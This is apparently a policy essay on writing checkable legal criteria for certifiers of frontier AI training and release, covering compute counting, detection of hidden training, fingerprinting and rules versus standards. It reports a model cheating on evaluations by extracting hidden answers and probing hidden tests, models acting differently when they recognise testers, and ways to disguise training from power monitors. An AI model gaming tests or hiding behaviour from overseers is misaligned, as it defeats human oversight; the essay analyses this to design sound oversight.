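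Only the agreed-upon procedures report is certain to mention test 17. The assurance practitioners may have noticed the gap and decided it wasn't material. They also decide how much evidence is enough, and a procedural certifier can't make either judgment.

ISAE 3000 is still useful to someone drafting criteria. It requires criteria that different practitioners can apply with reasonably consistent results, which rules out vague descriptions of expectations. The criteria must also be complete, meaning they can't omit factors that would affect readers' decisions. A closed list can easily meet the first requirement without meeting the second. For example, two certifiers will agree on whether 40 reports exist, but their certification won't cover what the reports found. If a legislature writes such a list into law, an auditor may not challenge it, because the standard normally presumes that criteria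 set by law are suitable.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how far readers can trust an audit of a frontier developer. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor can see and how much she accepts without checking.

| Level | Length | Access | Rough cost | Expected readiness, as of January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
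| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Use of several model versions, plus some internal information | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of test logs, computing records, safety documents, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, data, decisions and relevant staff | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
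| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for the top two levels assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

At AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. She can find dangerous capabilities that show up in standard tests and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents, but not hidden training runs or deliberate concealment. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks.

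An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence she gathers herself. She repeats a sample of the company's tests and checks that the model she examined is the one customers use. This can expose sloppiness and selective reporting, but she still assumes that what she didn't sample resembles what she did, and that nobody is actively deceiving her. She might conclude that the company followed its own release procedure for a particular deployment.

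AAL-3 covers all the company's activities and adds continuous monitoring. The auditor can catch most concealment, including undisclosed major training runs, if the accounts of the company's computing are good enough. She still assumes that the monitoring equipment works as intended. AAL-4 removes that assumption too. Several independent teams inspect facilities at short notice and take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and the result should be strong enough to support a treaty between rival states.

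These levels measure confidence, while the five kinds of statement differ in how much judgement they require. A statement that requires very little judgement can still require a great deal of assurance. For example, two people with full information would agree on whether a developer has another training run above the threshold, but confirming that it has none takes an AAL-3 audit. Until such audits are possible, a procedural certifier could sign only that the developer has declared in writing that it has no other run.

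### Counting the computation in a training run

Most frontier AI laws start from the amount of computation, so that is the fact most likely to appear on a training certificate. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) calculates it as the product of a chip's peak rate, its utilisation, the number of active seconds and the number of chips. Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that the chips achieve in practice, which is below 100% because they spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other.

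Take 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second and run at 40% utilisation:

- 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 = 8 × 10^18 operations a second
- 10^26 ÷ (8 × 10^18) = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days

At 35% utilisation the same chips need about 165 days. A 150-day run uses 1.04 × 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation and 9.1 × 10^25 at 35%. Whether the developer is above California's threshold therefore depends on a difference of five percentage points that nobody outside the company can easily check. Billing records don't help, since they show 72 million chip-hours either way.

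Other choices can also change the answer. Many engineers estimate training computation from the model's design, counting roughly six operations per parameter (a number the model learns) for each token (a fragment of text) processed in training. But developers often make the chips repeat part of the calculation to save memory, which can raise the actual count to about eight. A run of 8 × 10^25 operations by the first method would then be 1.07 × 10^26 by the second. A chip's peak rate is also ambiguous, because manufacturers quote higher rates for less precise arithmetic.

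The criterion must therefore name the counting method. A statute could require measured utilisation, which is more accurate but comes from the developer's own logs, or it could have the certifier multiply billed chip-hours by an assumed utilisation of 40%. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists a default utilisation as one option. The default probably suits a procedural certifier better, because two certifiers with the same bills will get the same answer. However, it would undercount the operations of an efficient developer. At 50% utilisation, the 20,000 chips reach 10^26 operations after 116 days, about a month before the formula would show that total.

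Most of the records needed for the calculation exist. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) says that frontier companies probably track their computing meticulously for cost reasons, and that the main difficulty is sorting it by use. The sorting matters here because California's count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and a company could record some of that work as experiments.

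Independent checks are less mature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 methods from currently deployable to speculative. Cloud providers' metadata and billing records can be used now, but each provider sees only its own customers, and a developer that owns its data centre has no outside provider. Tamper-resistant meters inside the chips still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widely enough used. Nvidia's H100 chips already have counters that track operations, but the company built them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone who wants to cheat.

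### Finding training that nobody declared

A correct count for a declared run does not show whether there were undeclared runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes an approach in which data-centre operators keep a register of workloads and show that enough of their chip-hours went to something other than a large training run. This depends on classifying the workloads correctly. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but in settings where nobody was disguising their workloads.

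Measuring electricity from outside avoids some of this dependence on the operator. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that a meter on the power feed can be separate from the hardware the operator controls, unlike utilisation counters and on-chip clocks. In April 2026 Ansari found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training this way, but two papers have since reported some.

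Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the repeating rhythm that training steps leave in a facility's power use. On simulated data, their method caught at least 96% of undisguised runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. They then tried eight ways to hide training, and only one worked, varying the amount of work in each step enormously. Its strongest form hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, though the detection method still caught at least 87% of such runs over a day. In small-scale training, an operator hiding this way needed between 93% and 267% more computation to get an equally good model.

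*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a monitor on 23.4 hours of current recorded from real hardware with a sensor looped around the supply cable. The monitor learned what permitted work looks like and flagged anything else. It detected all 188 episodes in which an operator alternated hidden training with declared work, after a median of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at that pace a monitor would raise about a thousand a year, and lawmakers would have to decide who investigates them. More seriously, if the operator is already training while the monitor learns what permitted work looks like, the monitor can miss later training without any sign of trouble.

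These results are promising for finding hidden training. They help less with the 35% or 40% question, and a certifier should not yet have to sign anything that depends on them alone.

### Hardware, code and data

A hardware criterion might be that the developer used the chips it declared, in the building it declared. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the amount, allocation and location of computing among the facts that people can verify today or in the near future. A certifier could compare a list of serial numbers with the provider's records and then visit the building. Using the chips themselves to verify what they computed is much further off. Experts' estimates to the board ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Those estimates concern verification between rival states, and a domestic certifier may be able to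 accept weaker evidence because it can rely on penalties for false records.

Code and data are easier to identify than to inspect. A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string calculated from a file, and changing one character in the file changes the string. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what a developer could record this way: datasets, training scripts, software versions, settings, chip types, start and end times, and the finished model. The developer signs the record and ties it to the exact file it releases. A certifier can then recalculate the fingerprint and compare it with the recorded one, a ministerial check that requires almost no judgment.

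Fingerprinting files is routine in the software industry, but generating the whole record automatically during training is newer. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working prototype, but it handles only training for classification and regression on tables and images, which is far simpler than training a frontier model.

A matching fingerprint doesn't prove that the model came from the data. Training the model again and comparing the weights can't settle the question either. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that small differences in scheduling and rounding build up over millions of steps, so the same procedure on the same machines produces different weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a way around this, in which the developer saves copies of the model throughout training and the verifier repeats only selected segments to see whether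 each leads approximately to the next copy. Repeating more than a few segments would take too much compute, so *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) adds less compute-intensive checks that can cover every segment. Someone still has to decide how closely the repeated segments must match the saved copies. A procedural certifier could apply a published tolerance, but these methods are not ready for frontier runs.

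Checking what the data contains is even harder. Verifiers could look at word frequencies or have another AI model read the data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats such methods as support for other checks, since none can achieve its verification goals alone. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that secure hardware records might one day confirm whether a developer used reinforcement learning or trained a model to follow a particular written constitution, but leaves open how to do so in practice. For now, a certificate should state that a dataset's fingerprint matches the one on file, and not that the developer trained the model only on permitted data, which a certifier cannot know.

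### Security controls and tests during training

A procedural certifier can't sign the statement "The model's weights are secure" because it claims that a control works. She can sign narrower statements: the list of accounts with access to the weights matches the approved list, an outside firm attempted a break-in and reported on a given date, and the developer closed every problem that the firm rated critical. The firm judges what is critical, and the certifier copies the rating. The criteria should also name the systems they cover because, as Brundage and colleagues warn, a company can protect its public service well while leaving its training machines and stored weights exposed.

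Tests during training use checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. A law could require a test every 2 × 10^25 operations, or about every 29 days in the 20,000-chip example. At 35% utilisation it would be every 33 days, so the counting method matters here too. The certifier compares the checkpoint's fingerprint with the one in the test report and checks the date. This is practical with existing tools if the developer keeps the files. An unfinished model may score low simply because it hasn't had its later training, so the result needs careful reading.

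### Facts about a deployment

The certificate for a release has to identify what the developer is releasing. If outsiders can download the weights, anyone can check the weights' fingerprint. But most frontier models run on servers the developer owns or rents, and customers see only the answers. The certifier then has to get direct access to the serving system or infer the model's identity from its behavior. At AAL-2, auditors would use statistical signatures to make that inference, so the law has to specify how close the match must be.

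A company can change a product's risk without changing the fingerprint of the model's weights, by changing the hidden instructions, filters, tools or memory, or by sending some users to another model. Brundage and colleagues call this problem configuration drift. A deployment certificate should therefore include a fingerprint of those settings and the time at which the certifier took it. The drafter also has to decide which changes count, since some settings may change several times a day.

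"The safeguards are active" is a good criterion if it means only that they are switched on. The certifier can check this by reading the settings and sending test requests from a set list, using ordinary customer accounts in case the company treats her own account differently. She can't certify that the safeguards are effective. Published reports are the easiest to certify. She checks that the report on the company's website contains the items the law requires, such as the seven in California's SB 53, and that it matches the copy in her records.

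Certifying that a test was completed seems almost as easy, but the report has to specify which version of the model the tester used. When the testing organisation METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it both the final model and a "railfree" version (METR 2026), presumably one without the usual safeguards. Testing the unprotected version helps show the worst that could happen if the safeguards failed, while testing the protected one gives a better picture of what customers will get. If the criterion refers only to "the model", the developer can file whichever result looks better.

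### How a score can hide a judgement

METR's evaluation also produced three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. The measurement was difficult because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In others it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests.

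| How METR treated cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Suppose a law allowed release only if a model's time horizon was under 24 hours. Even with a limit this precise, the law would have to specify which measurement method a procedural certifier should use, and whether to apply the limit to the estimate or to the top of its range. GPT-5.6 Sol would pass under METR's standard method and fail under the other two, and even the passing result has an interval that extends well past 24 hours.

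Even if the statement named the standard method, someone would still have to decide which attempts were cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. The result depends heavily on those decisions. Under a safety limit, the method also has a perverse effect, because cheating lowers a capable model's score and so makes it more likely to pass. Counting every success, including those achieved by cheating, avoids both problems and is the easiest rule to certify, but it gives the figure of more than 270 hours, which is far outside the range in which METR trusts its own tasks.

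METR didn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. That judgment may well be right, but it is an expert opinion, and another expert could reasonably disagree. A procedural certifier could state that METR ran the evaluation and reported those three numbers, but should not have to pick one. A legislature that wants a single number should wait for a test whose result depends less on how it is scored.

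### Test settings, and models that recognise tests

METR believes that the prompts and the exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats. A certificate that gives a score should therefore identify the task set, the prompts, the software around the model, the number of attempts, and how much compute the model could use. A certifier can check each of these against a protocol. If the protocol doesn't specify one, the developer can choose the value that suits it without breaking any rule.

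Fixed settings don't help if the model behaves differently because it is in a test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. Krywko describes a related effect that the research lab Transluce reported in August 2026. Researchers gave frontier models the same tasks but changed who appeared to be asking. The differences were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at AI laboratories. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says this is no longer visible in newer models.

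Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that random samples of ordinary use don't reveal new problems before they happen. A law could more modestly require testers to run the same tests under several apparent identities and report the scores separately. The certifier can confirm that they did this. Close scores are mildly reassuring that apparent identity doesn't affect the model's behaviour, but the model may still have detected other cues that it was being tested.

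The same problem makes a low count of bad behaviour hard to interpret. METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse misbehaviour. If a future model showed far fewer problems, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to hide them. METR doesn't think ordinary testing before release can distinguish a model that misbehaves less from one that hides it better, so a rule such as "no more than five detected incidents" would reward hiding. It would be safer for the certifier to confirm that the monitoring ran for the required period and that the developer handed over every incident in its log.

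## Drafting the criteria and the limits of authority

After choosing the statement, a drafter has to write the conditions behind it, and each condition will be either a rule or a standard. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is set. Lawmakers set the content of a rule, such as a speed limit of 70 miles an hour, before anyone acts. With a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", a court or official decides afterwards what it required in a particular case, so a driver may not know whether a speed was reasonable until a judge decides.

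A procedural certifier can apply only rules. If she has to decide what "adequate" means when she reviews a file, she is setting the standard herself, after the developer has already paid for the training run.

Kaplow's argument is mostly about cost. Rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to interpret, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them later. In an invented example, a precise cyber test costs $20 million to write and $100,000 to apply to each model. A standard of "adequate cyber safeguards" costs $2 million to write, plus $1 million in experts and lawyers for each model. After 20 models, both approaches have cost $22 million, and the rule is cheaper from then on. But if the test becomes outdated halfway through those 20 models and a new one costs another $20 million, the rule costs $42 million and the standard still costs $22 million. Rules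 therefore suit things that happen often and change slowly. Frontier releases are fairly frequent, but the technology changes fast.

*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 2012) treats the level of detail as separate from timing, so a long list isn't necessarily a rule. "The developer must file a test report" is a very crude rule, while a list of 60 factors for the certifier to weigh is a very detailed standard. Drafters who are nervous about discretion may be tempted to add factors, but this gives the certifier more to weigh.

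### Which requirements are ready to become rules

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, apply this choice to frontier AI. They call the looser kind of requirement a principle, and they place each requirement on a spectrum instead of choosing one approach for a whole law. A requirement can be more specific if experts understand the risk, if it is clear what behaviour would reduce it, and if developers need legal certainty. They then work through nine safety practices from a UK government paper of 2023, including these six:

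| Practice | How specific the law can be | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting information about models | Quite specific | The useful categories of information are fairly clear |
| Channels for reporting ordinary software flaws | Fairly specific | Bug bounty programmes already have settled norms |
| Security of model weights | In between | Security experts can write guidelines, but AI-specific attacks are uncertain |
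| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Abstract | The science is young, and developers know best how to draw out their own models' abilities |
| Preventing misuse | Abstract | The best techniques will probably change |
| Controls on training data | Abstract | Nobody knows the full range of risks that a dataset can pose |

The top row has held up well. California's seven-item transparency report, passed a year later, is a rule of just this kind.

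Their overall advice is less favourable to a procedural certifier. They want legislators to start with broad principles, have regulators and outside experts watch closely how developers comply, and move towards rules as good practice emerges. They think it is significantly easier to judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate than to specify those practices in advance. If that is right, a law that relied only on a procedural certifier would require officials to specify the practices in advance and bar them from the easier task of judging whether a company's practices are adequate.

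That advice depends on several assumptions that Schuett and colleagues list. One is that a handful of very rich developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty. The nineteen-day suspension of Anthropic's model in June 2026 suggests that developers' ability to cope is only part of the problem. De Mooy points out that every downstream customer felt the suspension too, and universities, health systems and banks now build on these models. Another assumption is that regulators have, or soon will have, the expertise to judge adequacy.

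*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* sets stricter conditions for giving officials this much discretion. The discretion should be necessary, the goal should outweigh the risks of trusting public servants with such power, and supervision should be capable of working. The paper argues that frontier AI warrants such discretion. A drafter can accept that argument and still give the top rows of the table to a certifier, provided that somebody else has the discretion the other rows need.

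### California's definition of an objective standard

California's Housing Accountability Act addresses a similar problem in housing by giving cities little room to refuse a project that meets their objective standards. Government Code section 65589.5 defines "objective" as involving "no personal or subjective judgment by a public official" and being verifiable against an "external and uniform benchmark or criterion" that both the official and the applicant can know.

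A height limit of 40 feet qualifies, unlike "compatible with the neighbourhood". For AI, "a test report dated no more than 60 days before release" would qualify, but "a recent test report" would not.

The words "external and uniform" rule out compliance with the developer's own frontier AI framework, a condition that several AI laws rely on. Each developer writes its own framework, so even if a certifier could apply each one without using judgement, two developers could get different results for identical behaviour.

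The requirement that the applicant can know the benchmark is harder to meet. A developer that has seen the questions in a cyber test can train its model on them, so testers need to keep some questions secret. The law can still state the scoring method, the pass mark and a fingerprint of the sealed questions, so that nobody can swap in harder ones later. De Mooy describes a precedent in export control. For decades the US government published thresholds, such as bit lengths for encryption, while keeping its assessment methods classified. A company could work out its obligations without seeing those methods. A developer facing a sealed AI test, however, knows the pass mark but can only estimate its model's score.

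### Five clauses that keep the role narrow

The simplest device is to write "shall" in place of "may":

> The certifier shall sign the certificate if the file meets every condition in Schedule 1, and shall refuse to sign if it does not.

"May sign" would let the certifier refuse even a complete file. The clause needs both a duty to sign complete files and a ban on signing incomplete ones, because the duty alone wouldn't stop her from signing an incomplete file. Even with "shall", a loose condition such as "shall sign if satisfied that the safeguards are adequate" leaves her plenty of discretion. "If satisfied" gives her as much of it as "adequate" does, because it makes her opinion the condition.

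Next comes a closed list:

> The conditions in Schedule 1 are the only conditions for a certificate. The certifier shall decide on the basis of the documents in Schedule 2 and shall not consider anything else.

The second sentence makes the list of evidence exhaustive, as well as the list of conditions. Without it, a certifier could keep asking for more documents until the developer gave up. Drafters should look for "including" and "such as", which can leave a list open, and check the last item especially carefully. In the FRONTIER Act, a US House of Representatives bill, the list of rules that the Under Secretary must write for outside assessors ends with "any other rules reasonably necessary" to run the scheme. That power is sensible for a rule-maker, but the same ending would make a certifier's list entirely open-ended.

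If a condition relies on an outside standard, the clause should give its version and date:

> "The Protocol" means version 2.1 of the Cyber Test Protocol, published on 1 March 2027, and no other version.

If the law cites a protocol without a date, the protocol's publisher can change the law by issuing a new edition. Schuett and colleagues warn that industry interests may dominate the bodies that write standards, so this is a practical concern. The drawback of citing a dated version is that the certifier has to keep using version 2.1 even after everyone knows that version 2.2 corrects a mistake.

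A test needs a name, a pass mark and a fixed number of attempts:

> The model meets this condition if it completes no more than 10 of the 40 tasks in the Protocol in each of three runs. The developer shall not submit further runs of the same version.

The number of attempts matters about as much as the pass mark. A model with an independent 25% chance of completing each task would complete 10 on average and stay within the limit in about 58% of runs. If the developer could run the test three times and report only the lowest score, the model would pass about 93% of the time. If the model had to stay within the limit in all three runs, it would pass about 20% of the time.

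Measured quantities also need a tolerance, and it has to be a number:

> The certifier shall treat a count of 9.5 × 10^25 operations or more as exceeding 10^26.

"Approximately 10^26" would be a standard. This clause makes the developer bear the uncertainty in the count. A legislature that wanted to favour developers could set the figure at 1.05 × 10^26.

The last device is a list of powers the certifier lacks. The best model is the US Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022, which governs the session of Congress that counts presidential electors' votes. The vice president usually presides over this session, and Congress passed the Act after Donald Trump pressed Vice President Mike Pence to reject votes in January 2021. The Act limits the presiding officer to "solely ministerial duties" and denies that officer any power to "solely determine, accept, reject, or otherwise adjudicate or resolve disputes"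 over electors or their votes.

The Act limits the role to "ministerial" duties and also lists forbidden acts. It includes the list because lawyers could argue about what "ministerial" covers, and it keeps the general limit because they could argue that any power missing from the list survives. Disputes go to Congress, where members can object and the two chambers decide.

> The certifier's duties are solely ministerial. The certifier has no power to add, waive or vary a condition, attach terms to a certificate, or assess whether a model is safe or beneficial. This section does not limit the duty to refer concerns under section 9.

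This clause omits the federal text's second "solely", before "determine", because that word might suggest that the certifier could decide such things jointly with someone else. The final sentence protects referral, since without it a certifier who noticed something alarming might conclude that the law forbade her to mention it.

### How one word can undo the design

Stanislaus County, California, had a groundwater well ordinance with several of the right features. It classified every well permit as ministerial unless the county health officer granted a variance, according to Perkins Coie's *County's Blanket Classification of All Well Permits As Ministerial Under CEQA* (2020). The ordinance gave discretion to a named official in a separate procedure, and ordinary permits were supposed to involve only checking. Because ordinary permits were classified as ministerial, they also did not undergo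 the state's environmental review.

The ordinance took its technical conditions from the state's well standards. One condition required an "adequate" horizontal distance between a well and any source of contamination. The standards listed distances in feet that were generally adequate, but officials could depart from them to suit the site.

In *Protecting Our Water and Environmental Resources v. County of Stanislaus* (2020), the California Supreme Court held, in an opinion by Justice Corrigan, that the county could not classify all these well construction permits as ministerial. At the Lectern's *Only some well construction permits are exempt from environmental review* (2020) explains that the county sometimes had authority to require a different location or deny the permit, and that this was "sufficient latitude" to make a permit discretionary, regardless of the ordinance's label.

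The court also rejected the environmental plaintiffs' argument that every permit was discretionary, as CEQA Developments' *Supreme Court Holds Stanislaus County Well Permit Decisions Under State Standards* (2020) reports. Hernandez and Golub (2020), in *California Supreme Court Declines to Find Permit Regime "Categorically" Discretionary Under CEQA*, read the decision to mean that whether a permit is discretionary depends on its circumstances.

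That result makes certification hard to predict. If an AI statute contains one vague word, a certificate could be ministerial for one release and discretionary for the next, and the developer might find out which only in court. The county's mistake is also easy to repeat, because a drafter who adopts an outside standard adopts its vague terms too. Citing the standard's version and date doesn't help if that version contains a word like "adequate".

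AI proposals can have the same weakness. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls for a "rules-based approach" to controlling deployment, but would allow restrictions when a model poses "substantial risks to public safety". Somebody has to decide which risks are substantial, however clear the procedure is.

The US House of Representatives bill shows one way to make a vague term more precise. Some of the duties it imposes depend on whether a developer has made a "substantial modification" to a model. The bill's definition of this term is nearly circular: a significant change in deployment that makes a new risk assessment necessary. But the Under Secretary would have 180 days to publish criteria for deciding which changes qualify. If those criteria were precise enough, they would turn the standard into a rule before a certifier had to apply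 it.

### Rewriting "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation"

To apply this phrase from the FRONTIER Act, outside assessors would have to weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one involving death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The bill gives no number for how much mitigation is enough.

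A checkable version might look like this:

| Part of the phrase | Checkable item | What a certifier can't take into account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of helping with weapons | A listed laboratory reports that the model, without its safeguards, stayed within the pass mark on a named test | Weapons work that the test doesn't cover |
| Risk of acting alone or evading control | The same laboratory reports a result within the limit on a second named test, for the exact version being released | A model that recognised the test and behaved better |
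| Mitigation | The filter blocked at least 990 of 1,000 sealed requests no more than 60 days before release | Attacks that people have invented since |
| Acceptable levels | An accountable body has signed a decision that the risk of this version is acceptable | Whether the decision is right |
| Benefits | No item | All of them |

The last row shows the biggest loss. Under the bill's wording, an assessor could conclude that a model with a worrying biology score should still go to hospitals because it is extraordinarily good at finding treatments, but a certifier with the list would have to refuse it. The list also leaves out probability, since a test score doesn't measure how likely anyone is to use the ability for an attack. And a model just inside every limit gets the same certificate as one far inside them, although several near misses together might worry an expert a great deal.

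In return, the result becomes much more predictable. The law can still include a weighing of benefits and risks by keeping the bill's definition as the question that the accountable body answers in the fourth row.

### Free-speech limits on licensing

American drafters have a constitutional reason to avoid open-ended criteria. When people need an official's permission before they speak, she can use a vague standard to silence those she dislikes, and this is hard to prove. In *Shuttlesworth v. City of Birmingham* (1969), the city could refuse a parade permit if it thought this necessary on grounds that included public welfare, safety, morals and convenience. The US Supreme Court held that such a law needs "narrow, objective, and definite standards". In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), a mayor could decide who put newspaper racks on city property and add any terms he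 thought necessary and reasonable. Because this discretion was itself the danger, the Court let a newspaper challenge the ordinance without first applying for a permit.

If releasing a model counts as speech, a statute that lets an official block anything not "safe to release" looks vulnerable to challenge, and one with a closed list of criteria looks much less so. In *City of Littleton v. Z.J. Gifts D-4* (2004), a case about an adult bookshop, the Supreme Court accepted ordinary court procedures for reviewing licence refusals, partly because the licensing criteria were objective and unrelated to what the shop sold. But a criterion about what a model will tell people, such as how to make a pathogen, depends on content, so courts might review it strictly even if it is precisely worded.

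No Supreme Court decision settles whether a release is speech. In *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel treated encryption source code as speech and ruled against export licensing rules that gave officials almost unlimited discretion. The full court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. *Junger v. Daley* (2000), from a different appeals court, also held that the First Amendment protects source code. But programmers write source code partly for other programmers to read, and nobody reads model weights that way. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial judge said she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

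A training run is probably a weaker candidate than a release, because the developer hasn't yet communicated anything. These cases are therefore a reason to prefer a closed list, particularly for releases, but a drafter shouldn't count on courts applying them to AI.

### Gaming, obsolescence and gaps

Critics of rules say that companies will follow the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars had software that recognised the official emissions test and cut pollution only while the test was running. In AI, developers can get around a compute threshold through later training that uses little compute. De Mooy points out that they can also structure their training to stay below the threshold, and that more efficient algorithms can make the threshold less meaningful.

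The usual reply is an anti-evasion rule. The US House of Representatives bill counts later fine-tuning towards the threshold, as California's SB 53 does, and adds together the revenue and AI spending of a developer and its affiliates, so splitting the accounts between companies wouldn't help. It is less clear about splitting the training. The bill counts the original run and any later training that "the developer" applies, so work by a sister company in between might escape. A tighter clause could say:

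> Training by an affiliate counts as training by the developer. If one run starts from weights that another run produced, the certifier shall add the two counts.

A specific rule like this stops only the tricks its drafter thought of. A general rule telling the certifier to disregard any arrangement whose main purpose is to avoid the law would stop more of them, but she would then have to judge the company's purpose. The statute can still include the general rule, as long as a court or enforcement agency applies it. Neither rule helps when the model itself behaves differently during a test.

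The two standard ways to keep criteria from becoming obsolete are scheduled revision and expiry dates. The bill uses revision. The Under Secretary would review the minimum requirements for frameworks every year and the thresholds at least every two years, and a change to a threshold would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. A threshold that went out of date just after a review could therefore stay uncorrected for about two and a half years, plus the time needed to write the new rule. If the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halved each year, developers could match a 10^26-operation run with about 1.8 × 10^25 operations after two and a half years.

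The bill also lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though more efficient training makes smaller runs more dangerous and so calls for lower thresholds. A drafter who wants the thresholds to keep up with the technology should allow changes in both directions.

An expiry date puts more pressure on lawmakers:

> Schedule 1 expires 12 months after it takes effect. The certifier shall not sign a certificate under an expired schedule.

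If the law forbids release without a certificate, missing the deadline would stop every release, so developers would press for a new list and anyone who wanted a moratorium would have a reason to delay it. If missing the deadline instead ended the certificate requirement, developers would benefit from delay. Either way, a deadline doesn't ensure that the new list is good, and a busy legislature may re-enact the old one.

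Revision may not lead to better rules. Schuett and colleagues note that US nuclear regulators began with specific requirements, which failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident, yet critics found them too burdensome. The regulators moved towards principles from the 1990s. They had started with an advantage that AI regulators lack, because early nuclear expertise was largely in government.

Gaps in the list are the hardest objection to answer, because every item can be current and honestly tested while the danger comes from something the list omits. De Mooy gives a likely example. Risk increasingly comes from systems of models that call one another, share memory and use tools. Neither a compute count nor a single model's cyber score captures this risk. A legislature could add a condition for such systems once it knew what to measure. Until then, a certifier who spots the problem can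 refer it but still has to sign the certificate. A final condition allowing her to refuse for "any other serious risk" would close the gap, but it would also make her a regulator.

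## Setting the effect of a signature, a refusal and silence

A closed list of criteria determines when the certifier should sign. The statute must also set the effect of her signature, of a refusal, and of her doing neither by the deadline.

The mildest option is to publish the certificate on a public register. Customers and insurers decide how much weight to give it, and a developer without one may still release its model. A mistaken refusal then does the developer little harm beyond embarrassment, so publication alone makes sense for the first year of an untested checklist.

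A certificate can also count as evidence in court. The presumption of reasonable care that California dropped from SB 813 would be a poor fit for a procedural certificate. If the certifier checked only that 40 test reports exist, an injured person would have to rebut the presumption even though the certifier never assessed whether the company was careful. A statute can avoid this by making the certificate evidence only of the facts stated in it.

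If a certificate is required to put a product on the market, as it is for some high-risk products under the EU's AI Act, a developer without one can still train the model and use it internally indefinitely.

The strongest effect is a hold point, a stage that work may not pass until a named person has signed. It can come well before there is anything to sell. In construction, for example, an inspector may have to see the steel reinforcement before anyone pours concrete over it.

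### Where a hold point could go

| Hold before | What the certifier can check by then | What waiting costs | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Security controls, declared chips, the test plan | Reserved chips sit idle | There is no model to test |
| The next part of a run | Test results for a checkpoint | Idle chips, unless the run continues | An unfinished model may score low |
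| Internal use | Tests of the finished model, the list of people and systems with access | The developer's own engineers wait | Internal use has no obvious starting point |
| Release | All of the above, plus filters and published reports | Lost sales, and perhaps a lost lead | The developer may have used the model for months already |

Stopping a run at checkpoints is expensive. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the 20,000 chips in the earlier example cost $960,000 a day. Four pauses of ten days each would waste about $38 million and add 40 days to a 145-day run. A cheaper rule would let the run continue while the certifier checks, but forbid it to pass the second checkpoint until she has signed for the first. She would have about 29 days, and no chips would sit idle if she finished in time. But the model would keep getting more capable while she read the file.

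Internal use needs a numerical definition. A researcher who types a question into a half-trained model is arguably using it already. The US House of Representatives bill covers internal use but does not define when it begins. A drafter could set the start at the moment when more than 20 employees have access, or when the model can first change the developer's own code.

Release is the easiest stage to police because outsiders can see it. A legislature that can manage only one hold point should probably put it there, though this does nothing about a model that misbehaves inside the company or is stolen from it.

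### Acceptance criteria for nuclear reactors

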